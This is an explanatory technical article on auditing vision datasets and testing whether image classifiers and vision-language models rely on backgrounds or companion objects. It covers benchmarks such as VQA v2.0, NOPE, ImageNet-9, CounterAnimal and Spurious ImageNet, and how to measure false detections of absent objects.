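Developers train vision-language models on questions and answers as well as on labelled pictures, so the audit has to include the questions. The equivalent of P(sheep | field) is the share of questions with a given opening that have the answer "yes". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the original VQA dataset, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was yes 98% of the time. As with questions beginning "Do you see a", this happened because the people who wrote them could see the picture.

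A dataset can have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall and still let a model guess the answer from a question's opening words. Questions beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time, which could partly offset an opening that usually had the answer "yes". Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the data question by question. They showed workers 24 pictures similar to the original picture and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. The resulting dataset, VQA v2.0, has about 1.1 million pairs of pictures and questions, almost twice as many as the original dataset.

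The winner of a 2016 VQA competition scored 60.4% on the original data but only 54.2% on the balanced data. Retraining it on a balanced set of about the original size raised the balanced score to 56.1%, and retraining it on the full balanced set raised it to 59.1%. A model given only the questions, without the pictures, still scored 41.4% on the balanced data, down from 48.2% on the original, so many answers could still be guessed from the questions alone.

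The method excluded questions that wrongly assume an object is present. Each question had to make sense for its picture, so workers could not pair "What is the woman doing?" with a picture without a woman. They could still choose a picture where the answer to "Is there a clock?" was no. For 22% of the questions they found no suitable picture, often because the object asked about was small and the similar pictures didn't contain it.

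*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap seven years later and found that only about 0.4% of the existing question data had an answer such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". To test models on such questions, the researchers generated 29,500 of them. They gave ChatGPT a picture's caption and object labels, and it listed objects that the caption did not mention, from things closely related to the scene to things unrelated to it. The researchers then inserted each object into a question template written by people, and ChatGPT reworded the result.

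Three annotators checked a sample of 150 questions and judged about 92% of them valid. When ChatGPT wrote questions in a single step, only about half were valid, and some asked about objects that were in the picture. All ten vision-language models in the study scored below 10% on questions whose answer was "none" or an equivalent, and they made more errors when the absent object suited the scene. The scoring may have lowered the results somewhat, because it accepted only a short list of words and could mark a correct answer wrong if it used others. About 8% of the questions were probably faulty too, but neither problem is large enough to explain scores that low.

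These figures describe datasets and models from 2016 and 2023. VQA v2.0 gave presence questions in the training data more "no" answers, and Das and colleagues hid the picture from the people asking. *Context-VQA* (2023) used a similar approach to collect new questions, giving some participants only a written description of the picture and the context in which it might appear. The researchers noted that this resembles the position of people who can't see the picture.

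Newer models still make the error. In the ReactBench test with erased objects, the older LLaVA-v1.6-7B was right 29.3% of the time and the best model, Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct, 64.5%. The more recent Qwen3.5-27B scored only 48.0%. Many of the questions were deliberately misleading, such as one asking what a skateboard's missing wheels were made of, so the scores aren't comparable with those on NOPE. The scores also don't indicate how many questions about absent objects were in each model's training data.

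### How an audit goes wrong

An audit based on a dataset's labels can be inaccurate because labels often omit objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel COCO's 5,000 validation pictures, and the number of labelled objects rose from 36,781 to 51,487. Part of the increase came from individually labelling objects that COCO had marked as a group. In a separate check of 600 pictures, experts found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new labels missed 6.1%.

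Missing labels most distort the counts that matter most, those of backgrounds without their usual object. Suppose the labels for the invented dataset omitted the bird in 10 of the 96 feeder pictures that have one. The audit would then count 14 feeders without birds instead of four. The gap would look much less serious, although 10 of those 14 pictures would contain a bird. Training on these labels would also penalise a model for detecting those birds. Similar omissions cause errors in POPE, a test of vision-language models that uses COCO's labels.

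Unlabeled objects usually affect an audit less than their share suggests. If the labels include one bird in a flock and omit the rest, the picture still counts as having a bird. Many of COCO's unlabeled objects are also small or ambiguous. Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 of them, but only 2,685 when they required a height of at least 40 pixels and 80% agreement on the class.

Wrong labels also make these counts less accurate. Luccioni and Rolnick had experts check ImageNet's pictures of wild animals and found that 12.3% had the wrong label. Only two of the 50 validation pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" showed one. In the class for cranes, 22% of the pictures showed herons or egrets. An audit based on the labels would count those as pictures with a crane, although they are target-absent.

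Datasets often have no scene labels. COCO's standard labels cover objects but not places, so an audit based on them can find that ties appear with people but not that boats appear on water. Liu and colleagues mention an extension, COCO-Stuff, that also labels backgrounds. For other collections, developers may have only captions or search terms, and someone describing a photo of a sheep has little reason to mention the grass. A developer who searches this text for fields may find empty ones more easily than ones with sheep, which would make the dataset look more balanced than it is.

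A model can supply the missing labels. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) used the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects, to produce a nearly complete set of object labels for COCO's 80 categories. Its documentation acknowledges that the model may have introduced errors. Random errors would make the counts less precise, but if the labelling model has the same bias that the audit is looking for, it would distort them systematically.

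Suppose a collection has 100 field pictures, 60 with sheep and 40 without, and the labelling model falsely detects sheep in 30 of the 40. The audit will count 90 pictures with sheep, so it will put P(sheep | field) at 0.9 instead of 0.6. A model trained on these labels will also learn the error. Scene labels can be wrong too, because a labelling model that learned what a feeder looks like from pictures full of birds may not recognise an empty one. Pictures of empty feeders are then left out of the feeder row, and the developer goes looking for pictures that the dataset already has.

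Asking people to approve the model's labels is only a partial remedy. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators who were shown a suggested class were more likely to choose it than annotators who were not. The effect was clear for PASCAL and for COCO's kitchen objects, but weak or absent for KITTI, a set of street scenes. A safer check is to have people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include pictures from outside the row being checked, because the unrecognised empty feeders would be there.

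## Testing whether a classifier depends on the background

An audit can show that backgrounds in a dataset help predict the labels, but a developer has to test the trained model to find out whether it uses them. The simplest test changes the background and keeps the object the same. A classifier that recognises a dog by its shape and fur should still label it "dog" when a coral reef replaces the lawn behind it.

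In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, a set of pictures for this purpose. Its nine broad classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The researchers formed them by merging 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes, because too few pictures in each narrow class came with a bounding box. They used only pictures with exactly one box, and kept 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class.

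### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

A bounding box always includes some scenery, so the researchers used an algorithm called GrabCut to find the object's outline. For the test pictures, they checked the results by hand and discarded cut-outs that missed the object or kept a lot of the background.

To make a background without its object, they covered the whole box with copies of the largest strip of scenery outside it. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network because it might have learned the associations they wanted to test and could, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect. They then combined the pieces into seven altered versions of each picture.

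| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out | From a picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out | Always from the next class in a fixed order |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with copied scenery | Unchanged |

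### The background gap

The background gap is the accuracy that a classifier loses when its objects move from backgrounds typical of their class to random ones:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Cut-outs have rough edges and traces of their old scenery, and a classifier may fail because of those defects. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures both have them, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely cancels their effect. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original pictures would mix the effect of the defects with the effect of changing the background.

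The ResNet-50 results show how much the control matters. Xiao and colleagues tested one copy trained on all of ImageNet and another trained on IN-9L, which has the same nine classes as ImageNet-9 and about four times as many pictures.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on IN-9L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
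| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

From Mixed-Same, where objects appear on other backgrounds of their own class, to Mixed-Rand, the second copy, trained on IN-9L, loses 14.3 points and the first loses 6.0. Their total losses from Original to Mixed-Rand are similar, at 20.7 and 19.9 points, and would suggest that the copies depend on backgrounds about equally. But those totals include the loss from Original to Mixed-Same, which is 6.4 points for the second copy and 13.9 for the first.

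Mixed-Same is an imperfect control because the classes are so broad that it can put a polar bear on a lion's savanna, a background typical of "carnivore" but not of polar bears. Some of the drop from Original to Mixed-Same may therefore come from unsuitable backgrounds, in which case the gap understates how much the classifier depends on the background. When the background's class is chosen at random, it is also the correct class about one time in nine. Excluding those cases would raise every gap by an eighth, for example from 14.3 points to 16.1.

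The researchers tested five network designs for each training set, and the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on IN-9L. They tested two possible reasons for the difference. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Changing the number of pictures, from a quarter of ImageNet-9's size to four times its size, made no noticeable difference, as the pasture example would predict. Their full results are less consistent, however, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 itself had a gap of 20.2 points, compared with 14.3 for IN-9L. They left open why training on ImageNet produced a smaller gap.

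Networks that scored higher on ImageNet were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but they also tended to have smaller gaps, meaning that they were harder to mislead with the background.

### Three other measurements from 2020

Xiao and colleagues also trained models on pictures with the object hidden. These models classified 40% to 50% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine classes. This result measures how much information the dataset's backgrounds contain, but an ordinary model may not use that information. When the researchers tested ordinary ResNet-50s on pictures in which copied scenery covered the object, the model trained on IN-9L was right 43.6% of the time and the one trained on ImageNet 17.8%. The object still contributes to these figures, because the size of the covered area is a clue to what was there.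 A model trained only on cut-out objects against black scored about 23% on pictures with hidden objects.

The researchers chose backgrounds to mislead a classifier as much as possible. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a false detection, such as reporting an insect when a dog is shown on a leaf from an insect picture. One background from an insect picture caused false detections with 52% of the non-insect objects.

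The 87.5% figure describes the worst background for each object, so it could be high even if the average background rarely caused an error. If each of 1,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.2% chance of overriding a particular object, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. Real backgrounds are not independent, and a few were far more harmful than the rest, but the example shows why 87.5% is not an error rate.

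The researchers also estimated how many pictures a model could classify only with the help of the background. They counted the pictures that the model got right originally but got wrong when the same object appeared on a random background. For a model trained on ImageNet-9, this was about 35% of the pictures. The estimate is probably too high because it lacks the Mixed-Same control. The model's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the original pictures to 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, but more than a third of that drop had already occurred on Mixed-Same (73.8%), where the background still matched the class. The original background misled the model, and a random one did not, in only about 3% of the pictures.

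### Gaps in newer models

All of these results are for networks from 2020 or earlier. *LeVLJEPA*, a 2026 paper on training image models from captioned pictures, reports ImageNet-9 results for three models of the same size that differ only in training method.

| Training method | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.1 points |
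| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.3 points |

The gaps are a modest improvement on the 13 to 22 points of the networks trained on IN-9L, which is the fairest comparison. They look no better than many gaps from 2020, but not all of those are directly comparable, because the researchers kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output, using the original ImageNet-9 pictures. That classifier could learn the link between class and background from those pictures even if the model beneath it gave scenery no special weight.

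*LeVLJEPA* ranks its own method first because that method loses the least accuracy between Original and Mixed-Rand. SigLIP's background gap is 0.2 points smaller, but that is about eight of the 4,050 test pictures, too few to tell which method is better.

Other results suggest smaller gaps in models that never trained on ImageNet-9. CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with their captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that a large CLIP model was right on 91.9% of Mixed-Rand pictures. They do not give its accuracy on Mixed-Same, but the gap can't exceed 8.1 points because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

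Comparing models on ImageNet-9 also requires a consistent way to convert a 1,000-class model's answers into nine classes. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) evaluates 24 ready-made ImageNet classifiers by adding up the probabilities of all the narrow classes in each broad one. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 25% to one breed of dog, 20% to another and 30% to a species of fish. This method counts its answer as "dog", with a total of 45%, even though the fish is the most probable single class.

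### Following a background through the network

The background gap measures how much a classifier's answers depend on the background. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, asked at what stage of processing that dependence becomes hard to remove. They studied two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the scene and a companion object are spurious cues. They ran additional tests on ImageNet-9.

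Each test needs two versions of a picture, such as a bird on water and the same bird without the water. The classifier processes both. At one layer, the researchers take the internal values at the background's position in the first run, replace them with the values from the second, and let the remaining layers finish. They then calculate how much of the cue's effect the swap has withdrawn:

share withdrawn = (score with cue − score after swap) / (score with cue − score without cue)

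The score is the network's raw output for the class it originally chose. If that score is 8 with the water and 5 without it, a swap that lowers it to 5.3 removes 90% of the water's effect, while a swap that lowers it only to 7.7 removes 10%.

Swaps at early layers removed much of the effect, while swaps at late layers removed very little. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and the classifier, there was a point after which swaps at three layers in a row removed no more than 20% of the effect. The median location of this point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Before this point, traces of the background had usually begun to spread to other positions, which in Waterbirds include those of the bird.

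Wang and Lu describe this as classifiers continuing to use a cue after its removal, but they removed the cue partway through the network. A classifier given a picture without water cannot use water as a cue, so their finding does not undermine tests that change the picture itself. It suggests that a developer cannot cancel a background's influence by blanking out its position in a late layer. Some information about the background will already have spread to other positions, because each layer of these networks combines information from different positions. The percentages do not measure how often classifiers rely on backgrounds, because the researchers kept only pairs in which removing the cue had clearly lowered the score.

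The researchers used the finding to add a small network that replaces the background's internal values before the point of no return. Averaged over both classifiers, this correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst) from 75.8% to 93.8%. Removing the background from the input picture raised it only to 85.7%, and lowered accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings from 98.1% to 93.0%. But the correction needs a person or another program to outline the background in every new picture.

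### Photographs without editing

Another way to test a classifier is to use real photographs of the same kind of animal in different places. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this for 45 ImageNet animals and called the dataset CounterAnimal.

They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife. They removed photographs that were wrongly labelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, sky and road.

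The researchers used a CLIP model to make the final selection. They measured its accuracy for each animal on each background, with all 1,000 ImageNet names as possible answers, and kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5%. For each of these animals, the photographs on the background with the highest accuracy went into the "easy" group (7,174 in total), and those on the background with the lowest accuracy went into the "hard" group (5,926 in total).

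| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

*SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the photographs for a different purpose, calls the two groups "common" and "uncommon". Those names fit a polar bear on snow and one on grass, but the groups were distinguished by the model's accuracy, which did not require counting how often each animal appears in each place.

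Over the whole dataset, the accuracy of the model used to select the backgrounds fell from 67.1% on the easy group to 37.0% on the hard group, a drop of 30.2 points. Part of this drop comes from the selection itself, because choosing a model's best and worst backgrounds favours pairs where chance has widened the difference. Models not used in the selection give a fairer measure. Accuracy fell by 22 to 24 points for three CLIP models of the same design trained on other data. The smallest drop among all the CLIP models was 9.4 points.

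The amount of training data made little difference. For one mid-sized design, the drop was 20.9 points after training on 400 million captioned pictures and 20.0 points after training on 2 billion. Filtering the data helped more. The same design dropped by 16.1 and 14.4 points after training on two collections strictly filtered for quality. Larger models also did better. Among models trained on the same 2 billion pictures, the drop was 20.0 points for the mid-sized design and 10.6 points for the largest.

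ImageNet classifiers dropped by 7.7 to 20.3 points. Models of the same design give a clearer comparison. ViT-B/16 dropped by 10.0 points after training on ImageNet and by 14.4 to 20.9 points as part of a CLIP model. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these spurious cues, but they used a CLIP model to pick the photographs, which weakens the evidence. A set picked using an ImageNet classifier might well favour CLIP, as earlier tests designed around ImageNet's weaknesses did. CounterAnimal better supports the narrower claim that training on an enormous and varied collection of captions has not eliminated CLIP's dependence on the background.

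The researchers also tested two vision-language models, giving them only 20 possible names for each picture. MiniGPT4's accuracy dropped from 48.0% to 39.7%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops are small partly because the models named so few of the easy animals correctly.

### Spurious or simply harder?

A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, whereas one in a tree is more likely to have its wings folded and leaves in front of it. If a classifier does worse on vultures in trees, the cause may be the tree, the folded wings or the leaves. Comparing unedited photographs cannot separate these explanations.

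Rubinstein and colleagues tried to separate the background's effect from other causes of the drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs. They replaced the background of each CounterAnimal photograph with grey and enlarged the animal. If the background were the only cause, the drop should have disappeared, but for a large CLIP model it shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. The researchers infer that factors other than the background account for about 8 to 10 points of the drop.

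The researchers took the animal to be whichever outlined region led the model to give the highest probability to the correct answer, so their test used the true label, but a second method that didn't use the label left almost the same drop, 8.8 points instead of 8.5. The quality of the outlines is a more serious problem. With a less accurate outlining program, the remaining drop was 12.7 points, perhaps because more scenery stayed in view. Enlarging the animals may also have made the hard ones easier to recognize for reasons unrelated to scenery. The split between 6.5 points for the background and 8.5 for everything else is therefore only approximate, but it shows that the full drop does not measure reliance on backgrounds.

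### Which test to use

ImageNet-9 gives stronger evidence that the background causes the drop in accuracy. The same cut-outs appear in Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so the animals' poses, sizes and lighting cannot explain the gap. Rough edges might still explain a little of it, since a fringe of leftover grass blends into another lawn but stands out against a reef. The main limitation is that the test uses unrealistic pictures, such as dogs on reefs, so a 14-point gap doesn't mean that accuracy will fall by 14 points on photos taken in a new park.

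CounterAnimal is closer to that practical question because all its photographs show real animals where people found them. It can show that a classifier does worse in some settings, but not why.

As a compromise, researchers can generate the backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a benchmark that places 33 ImageNet classes, including slugs and submarines, in the same set of generated settings, such as snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes. Every class appears in every setting, so no class has easier backgrounds than another. But the image generator may have learned its own associations between objects and places, which is why Xiao and colleagues filled the holes in their images with copied strips.

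To find out whether the background causes a classifier's errors, a developer should build small versions of Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand from the objects and scenes that matter in its intended use. If the accuracy gap between the two sets is large, training on randomised backgrounds is a possible remedy, since it can nearly close the gap. Unedited photographs from a new site are better for predicting accuracy there, and greying out their backgrounds can give a rough idea of how much of any drop is due to the scenery. With either approach, the developer also needs to test images with no object, because a classifier that names every visible dog correctly may still report one on an empty lawn.

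The number of pictures limits how small a gap any of these tests can detect. With 200 objects and accuracies of 90% and 76%, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points if the errors on the two versions are independent. With ImageNet-9's 4,050 test pictures, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

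## Testing a classifier on scenes without the object

The most direct way to measure false detections is to give a classifier pictures without the object and count how often it still predicts the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet classifiers in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, using real photographs, such as ones of bird feeders without hummingbirds.

### When the cue alone is enough

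Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features. A feeder is a correlated feature of hummingbirds because it often, but not always, appears with them. It becomes a spurious feature, or spurious cue, if the classifier uses it as evidence for "hummingbird". It is harmful only if a feeder with no hummingbird is enough to make the classifier predict "hummingbird". If the feeder only makes the classifier slightly more confident about a visible hummingbird, it is spurious but not harmful.

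Harmful features cause two types of failure. One is spurious class extension, in which the classifier applies a class name to pictures that contain the cue but not the object. It labels empty feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because ImageNet-1k has no class for feeders, so its test set probably includes few pictures of empty ones.

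A spurious shared feature is a cue that appears with two classes, but more often with one of them. In ImageNet, water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". This error lowers test accuracy because "fountain" is also one of the classes.

A feeder can make a classifier both report an absent hummingbird and miss an animal that is in the photograph. Some of the feeder photographs that classifiers labelled "hummingbird" showed bees. ImageNet has no correct class for an empty feeder, but it does have a "bee" class, so a correct label was available for these photographs.

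*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) provides further evidence that a cue can override a visible object. It tested classifiers on computer-generated pictures that showed the correct object in front and a cue for another class, but no object of that other class. ConvNeXt-Large, a strong ImageNet classifier, recognised a peafowl in all the pictures of a peafowl alone but in only 88.2% of those that also showed firemen. The much older AlexNet dropped from 100% to 4.6%. Image generators can draw crowded scenes badly, so poor drawing may account for some of the drop.

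### Searching a trained classifier for its cues

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues in a trained network, which can reveal ones that are missing from an audit's list. The last layer of their network, a ResNet-50, computes each class score from 2,048 numbers, the last-layer features φ(x) of picture x. For class k, the first step is to multiply each feature by the weight that the class gives it:

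ψₖ(x) = wₖ × φ(x), entry by entry

The entries of ψₖ(x), plus a constant, add up to the class score. The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which ψₖ varies most among the training pictures of class k. Each direction vₗ is a component, and its contribution to the score is

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (position of ψₖ(x) along vₗ, measured from the class average)

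The class score is then a sum of contributions:

score of class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + a constant for the class

Suppose the last layer had only two features and, after weighting, both were 5 above the hummingbird average for a photograph of a feeder. If the components are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the photograph's positions along them are 7 and 1. Multiplying each position by the sum of that component's entries gives α₁ = 7 × 1.4 = 9.8 and α₂ = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The total is 10, the same as for the two features, but nearly all of it comes from one component. If the training pictures with the highest α₁ all show feeders, the feeder is probably raising the score. Neuhaus and colleagues also use this sum to correct trained models, in a method called SpuFix.

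Nobody could inspect 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, so the researchers took the 128 components that varied most in each class. They generated a picture for each one by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels, within a limit, to make α as large as possible. They then kept the ten components whose pictures got the highest probability for the class. If a picture shows a feeder without a bird and the network still assigns a high probability to "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that label. Generating the pictures requires an adversarially robust network, which is trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels, because the same procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

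A person then looked at each generated picture, the five training pictures with the highest α, and heat maps of the areas that raised α. They marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training pictures all showed that same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet-1k. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed those they disagreed about, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

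A feeder was visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one was visible in another 15%. A cue can thus be harmful even if most pictures of the object lack it. The feeder was such good evidence of a hummingbird because, according to Neuhaus and colleagues, hummingbird feeders appear in no other class in the training set. An audit that calculated only P(feeder | hummingbird), and not P(hummingbird | feeder), would probably miss this association.

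### The Spurious ImageNet test set

The search identifies cues that may be harmful, and photographs of a cue without the object can confirm which ones are. For 100 of the features, each from a different class, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by their α. For each feature, they selected 75 photographs that two people agreed showed the cue but not the object. These 7,500 photographs make up the Spurious ImageNet test set.

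Real photographs of scenes without the object avoid the problems of masking it. A mask that follows the object's outline still shows its shape, while a rectangular one can cover much of the scene. The mask can also cause the false detection. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested a ResNet-50 on a photograph of a garden spider on its web. The model labelled parts of the web "spider web", but some of these labels changed to "garden spider" when a solid patch covered the spider. They changed back to "spider web" when an image generator replaced the spider with more web. Placing the same patch on this spiderless picture brought back "garden spider". This was only one picture, but it shows why developers shouldn't assume that masking an object is equivalent to removing it.

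The Spurious ImageNet score compares the 75 photographs for each class, which show only the cue, with ImageNet test pictures that contain the object. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier assigns the class a higher probability for a random picture with the object than for a random picture with only the cue. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier ranks every picture with the object above every picture without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the mean AUC over the 100 classes for some of the classifiers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested.

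| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L CLIP | 2 billion captioned pictures, then 1k | 88.2% | 0.912 |
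| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |

More accurate classifiers tended to score better, with exceptions such as ResNet-101, which scored well below the smaller ResNet-50. The training data made a clearer difference. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Training on it first raised the score of ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910 and that of ViT-B from 0.850 to 0.917. Before their final training on ImageNet-1k, the two models had scored even higher, at 0.943 and 0.931.

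This fits the idea that a classifier depends less on a cue that has its own label. But ImageNet-21k also has many more pictures, and the CLIP model did about as well after training on captions. A separate label also isn't always enough. ImageNet-21k has classes for both "flag" and "flagpole", but models trained on it still had trouble telling a flag without a pole from a flagpole.

### Rankings and actual false detections

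A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many false detections. If it gave every picture with a hummingbird a probability of 99% and every empty feeder 90%, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but it would detect a hummingbird at every feeder. For the class "quill", whose cue is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L first trained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 but detected a quill in more than 70% of the photographs without one. For "puck", it made a false detection in all 75 photographs. The puck is tiny or out of sight in many ImageNet pictures of ice hockey, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier never learned to recognise it.

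*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of false detections for six classes and four classifiers.

| Class (cue) | ResNet-50, first version | ResNet-50, second version | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeders, red flowers) | 60% | 37% | 93% | 33% |
| Freight car (graffiti) | 73% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
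| Fireboat (water jet) | 67% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Gondola (houses, river) | 49% | 73% | 99% | 51% |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Koala (plants, trees) | 48% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

These rates are much higher than a user should expect with ordinary photographs, because a photograph could enter Spurious ImageNet only if at least two of four classifiers had already labeled it as the absent object. The set is therefore good for comparing classifiers but not for estimating how often one will fail. The comparison may also be unfair to the four classifiers used for selection, which included the robust ResNet-50 in the AUC table. This bias is probably not the main reason for that model's low AUC, because another robust ResNet-50 that was not used for selection scored only 0.651.

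To check their results without this selection, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs for each of three cues without consulting any classifier. The robust ResNet-50 classified six of ten feeders as "hummingbird", eight of ten canals or buildings as "gondola" and seven of ten US flags as "flagpole". These features are therefore harmful even in photographs chosen without a classifier. But six false detections in ten pictures are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and the model tested was the least accurate in the AUC table.

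A cue can be described too broadly or too narrowly. MaungMaung and colleagues found that the classifier labelled one red flower a "hummingbird" until they changed the flower's colour. A developer who tests only green hummingbird feeders could miss a problem with red ones.

### Results from 2026

More recent tests have used a wider range of scenes. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet validation pictures with a program that fills the hole to match its surroundings. The program often left traces of the object, so they repeated the filling where necessary and discarded results that looked wrong. They then tested 35 classifiers, the newest of which use designs from 2023. On average, six representative models gave the missing object's class as their first answer for 13.3% of the pictures, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For some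 of the 35, the missing class was among the top five answers for up to about 40% of the pictures.

The 13.3% is closer to an ordinary failure rate than the figures from Spurious ImageNet, since the researchers did not choose the pictures because they misled classifiers. It still leaves out some false detections, such as an answer of "goose" when the missing object was a duck. About a quarter of the first answers that didn't name the missing object were among the 25 classes most similar to it, and some of these probably named absent objects too. Other answers, such as "seashore" or "valley", correctly described the scene.

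Models from the BEiT and ConvNeXt families predicted the missing object most often, although several of them are among the best on Spurious ImageNet. A classifier with no "none of these" option has to pick a class, and one that has learned which animals live in which places is more likely to pick the missing animal. Its AUC on Spurious ImageNet can still be high if it gives that animal a much higher probability when the animal is visible.

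Classifiers can often recognise some classes even when the object is hidden. Karjauv covered the objects in ImageNet pictures and had five classifiers label each cell of a coarse grid over the rest. In 25% to 38% of the pictures, at least one background cell still got the covered object's class. One cell is not enough to decide the label of the whole picture, and the covering may have caused some of these answers, as with the spider. But for basketball, volleyball and bearskin (a tall fur hat), this happened in at least 96% of the pictures with several classifiers. *Corner Cases* (2025) lists the same three among the classes that a ConvNeXt model recognised most easily after a program had filled in the object's place. That method leaves no solid patch, so the patch is unlikely to explain the result for these classes.

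The problem also occurs in specialised datasets. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) describes classifiers trained on eight agricultural and plant datasets and tested on small patches that were mostly background. The classifiers did better than chance on six of the eight. On WeedCrop, accuracy was 92.2% on whole pictures and 91.1% on the patches. Some patches may have included bits of plant, but such a small drop is reason to suspect that the soil or lighting indicates the class. Testing a classifier on background patches cropped from an existing test set is an easy first check.

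Rewording the phrases that CLIP models compare with pictures seems to help little. *From What to How* (2025) reports that longer class names and different phrasings had little effect on how well the models separated pictures containing the object from pictures with only the cue.

### Testing one's own model

The test starts with the audit's list of scenes and companion objects. For each one, the developer collects images that show it without the target object, preferably taken where people will use the model and with the cameras they will use. To estimate a failure rate, the developer must choose the images without looking at the model's answers. Sorting a large collection by the model's score finds failures faster, but it inflates the failure rate, as in Spurious ImageNet.

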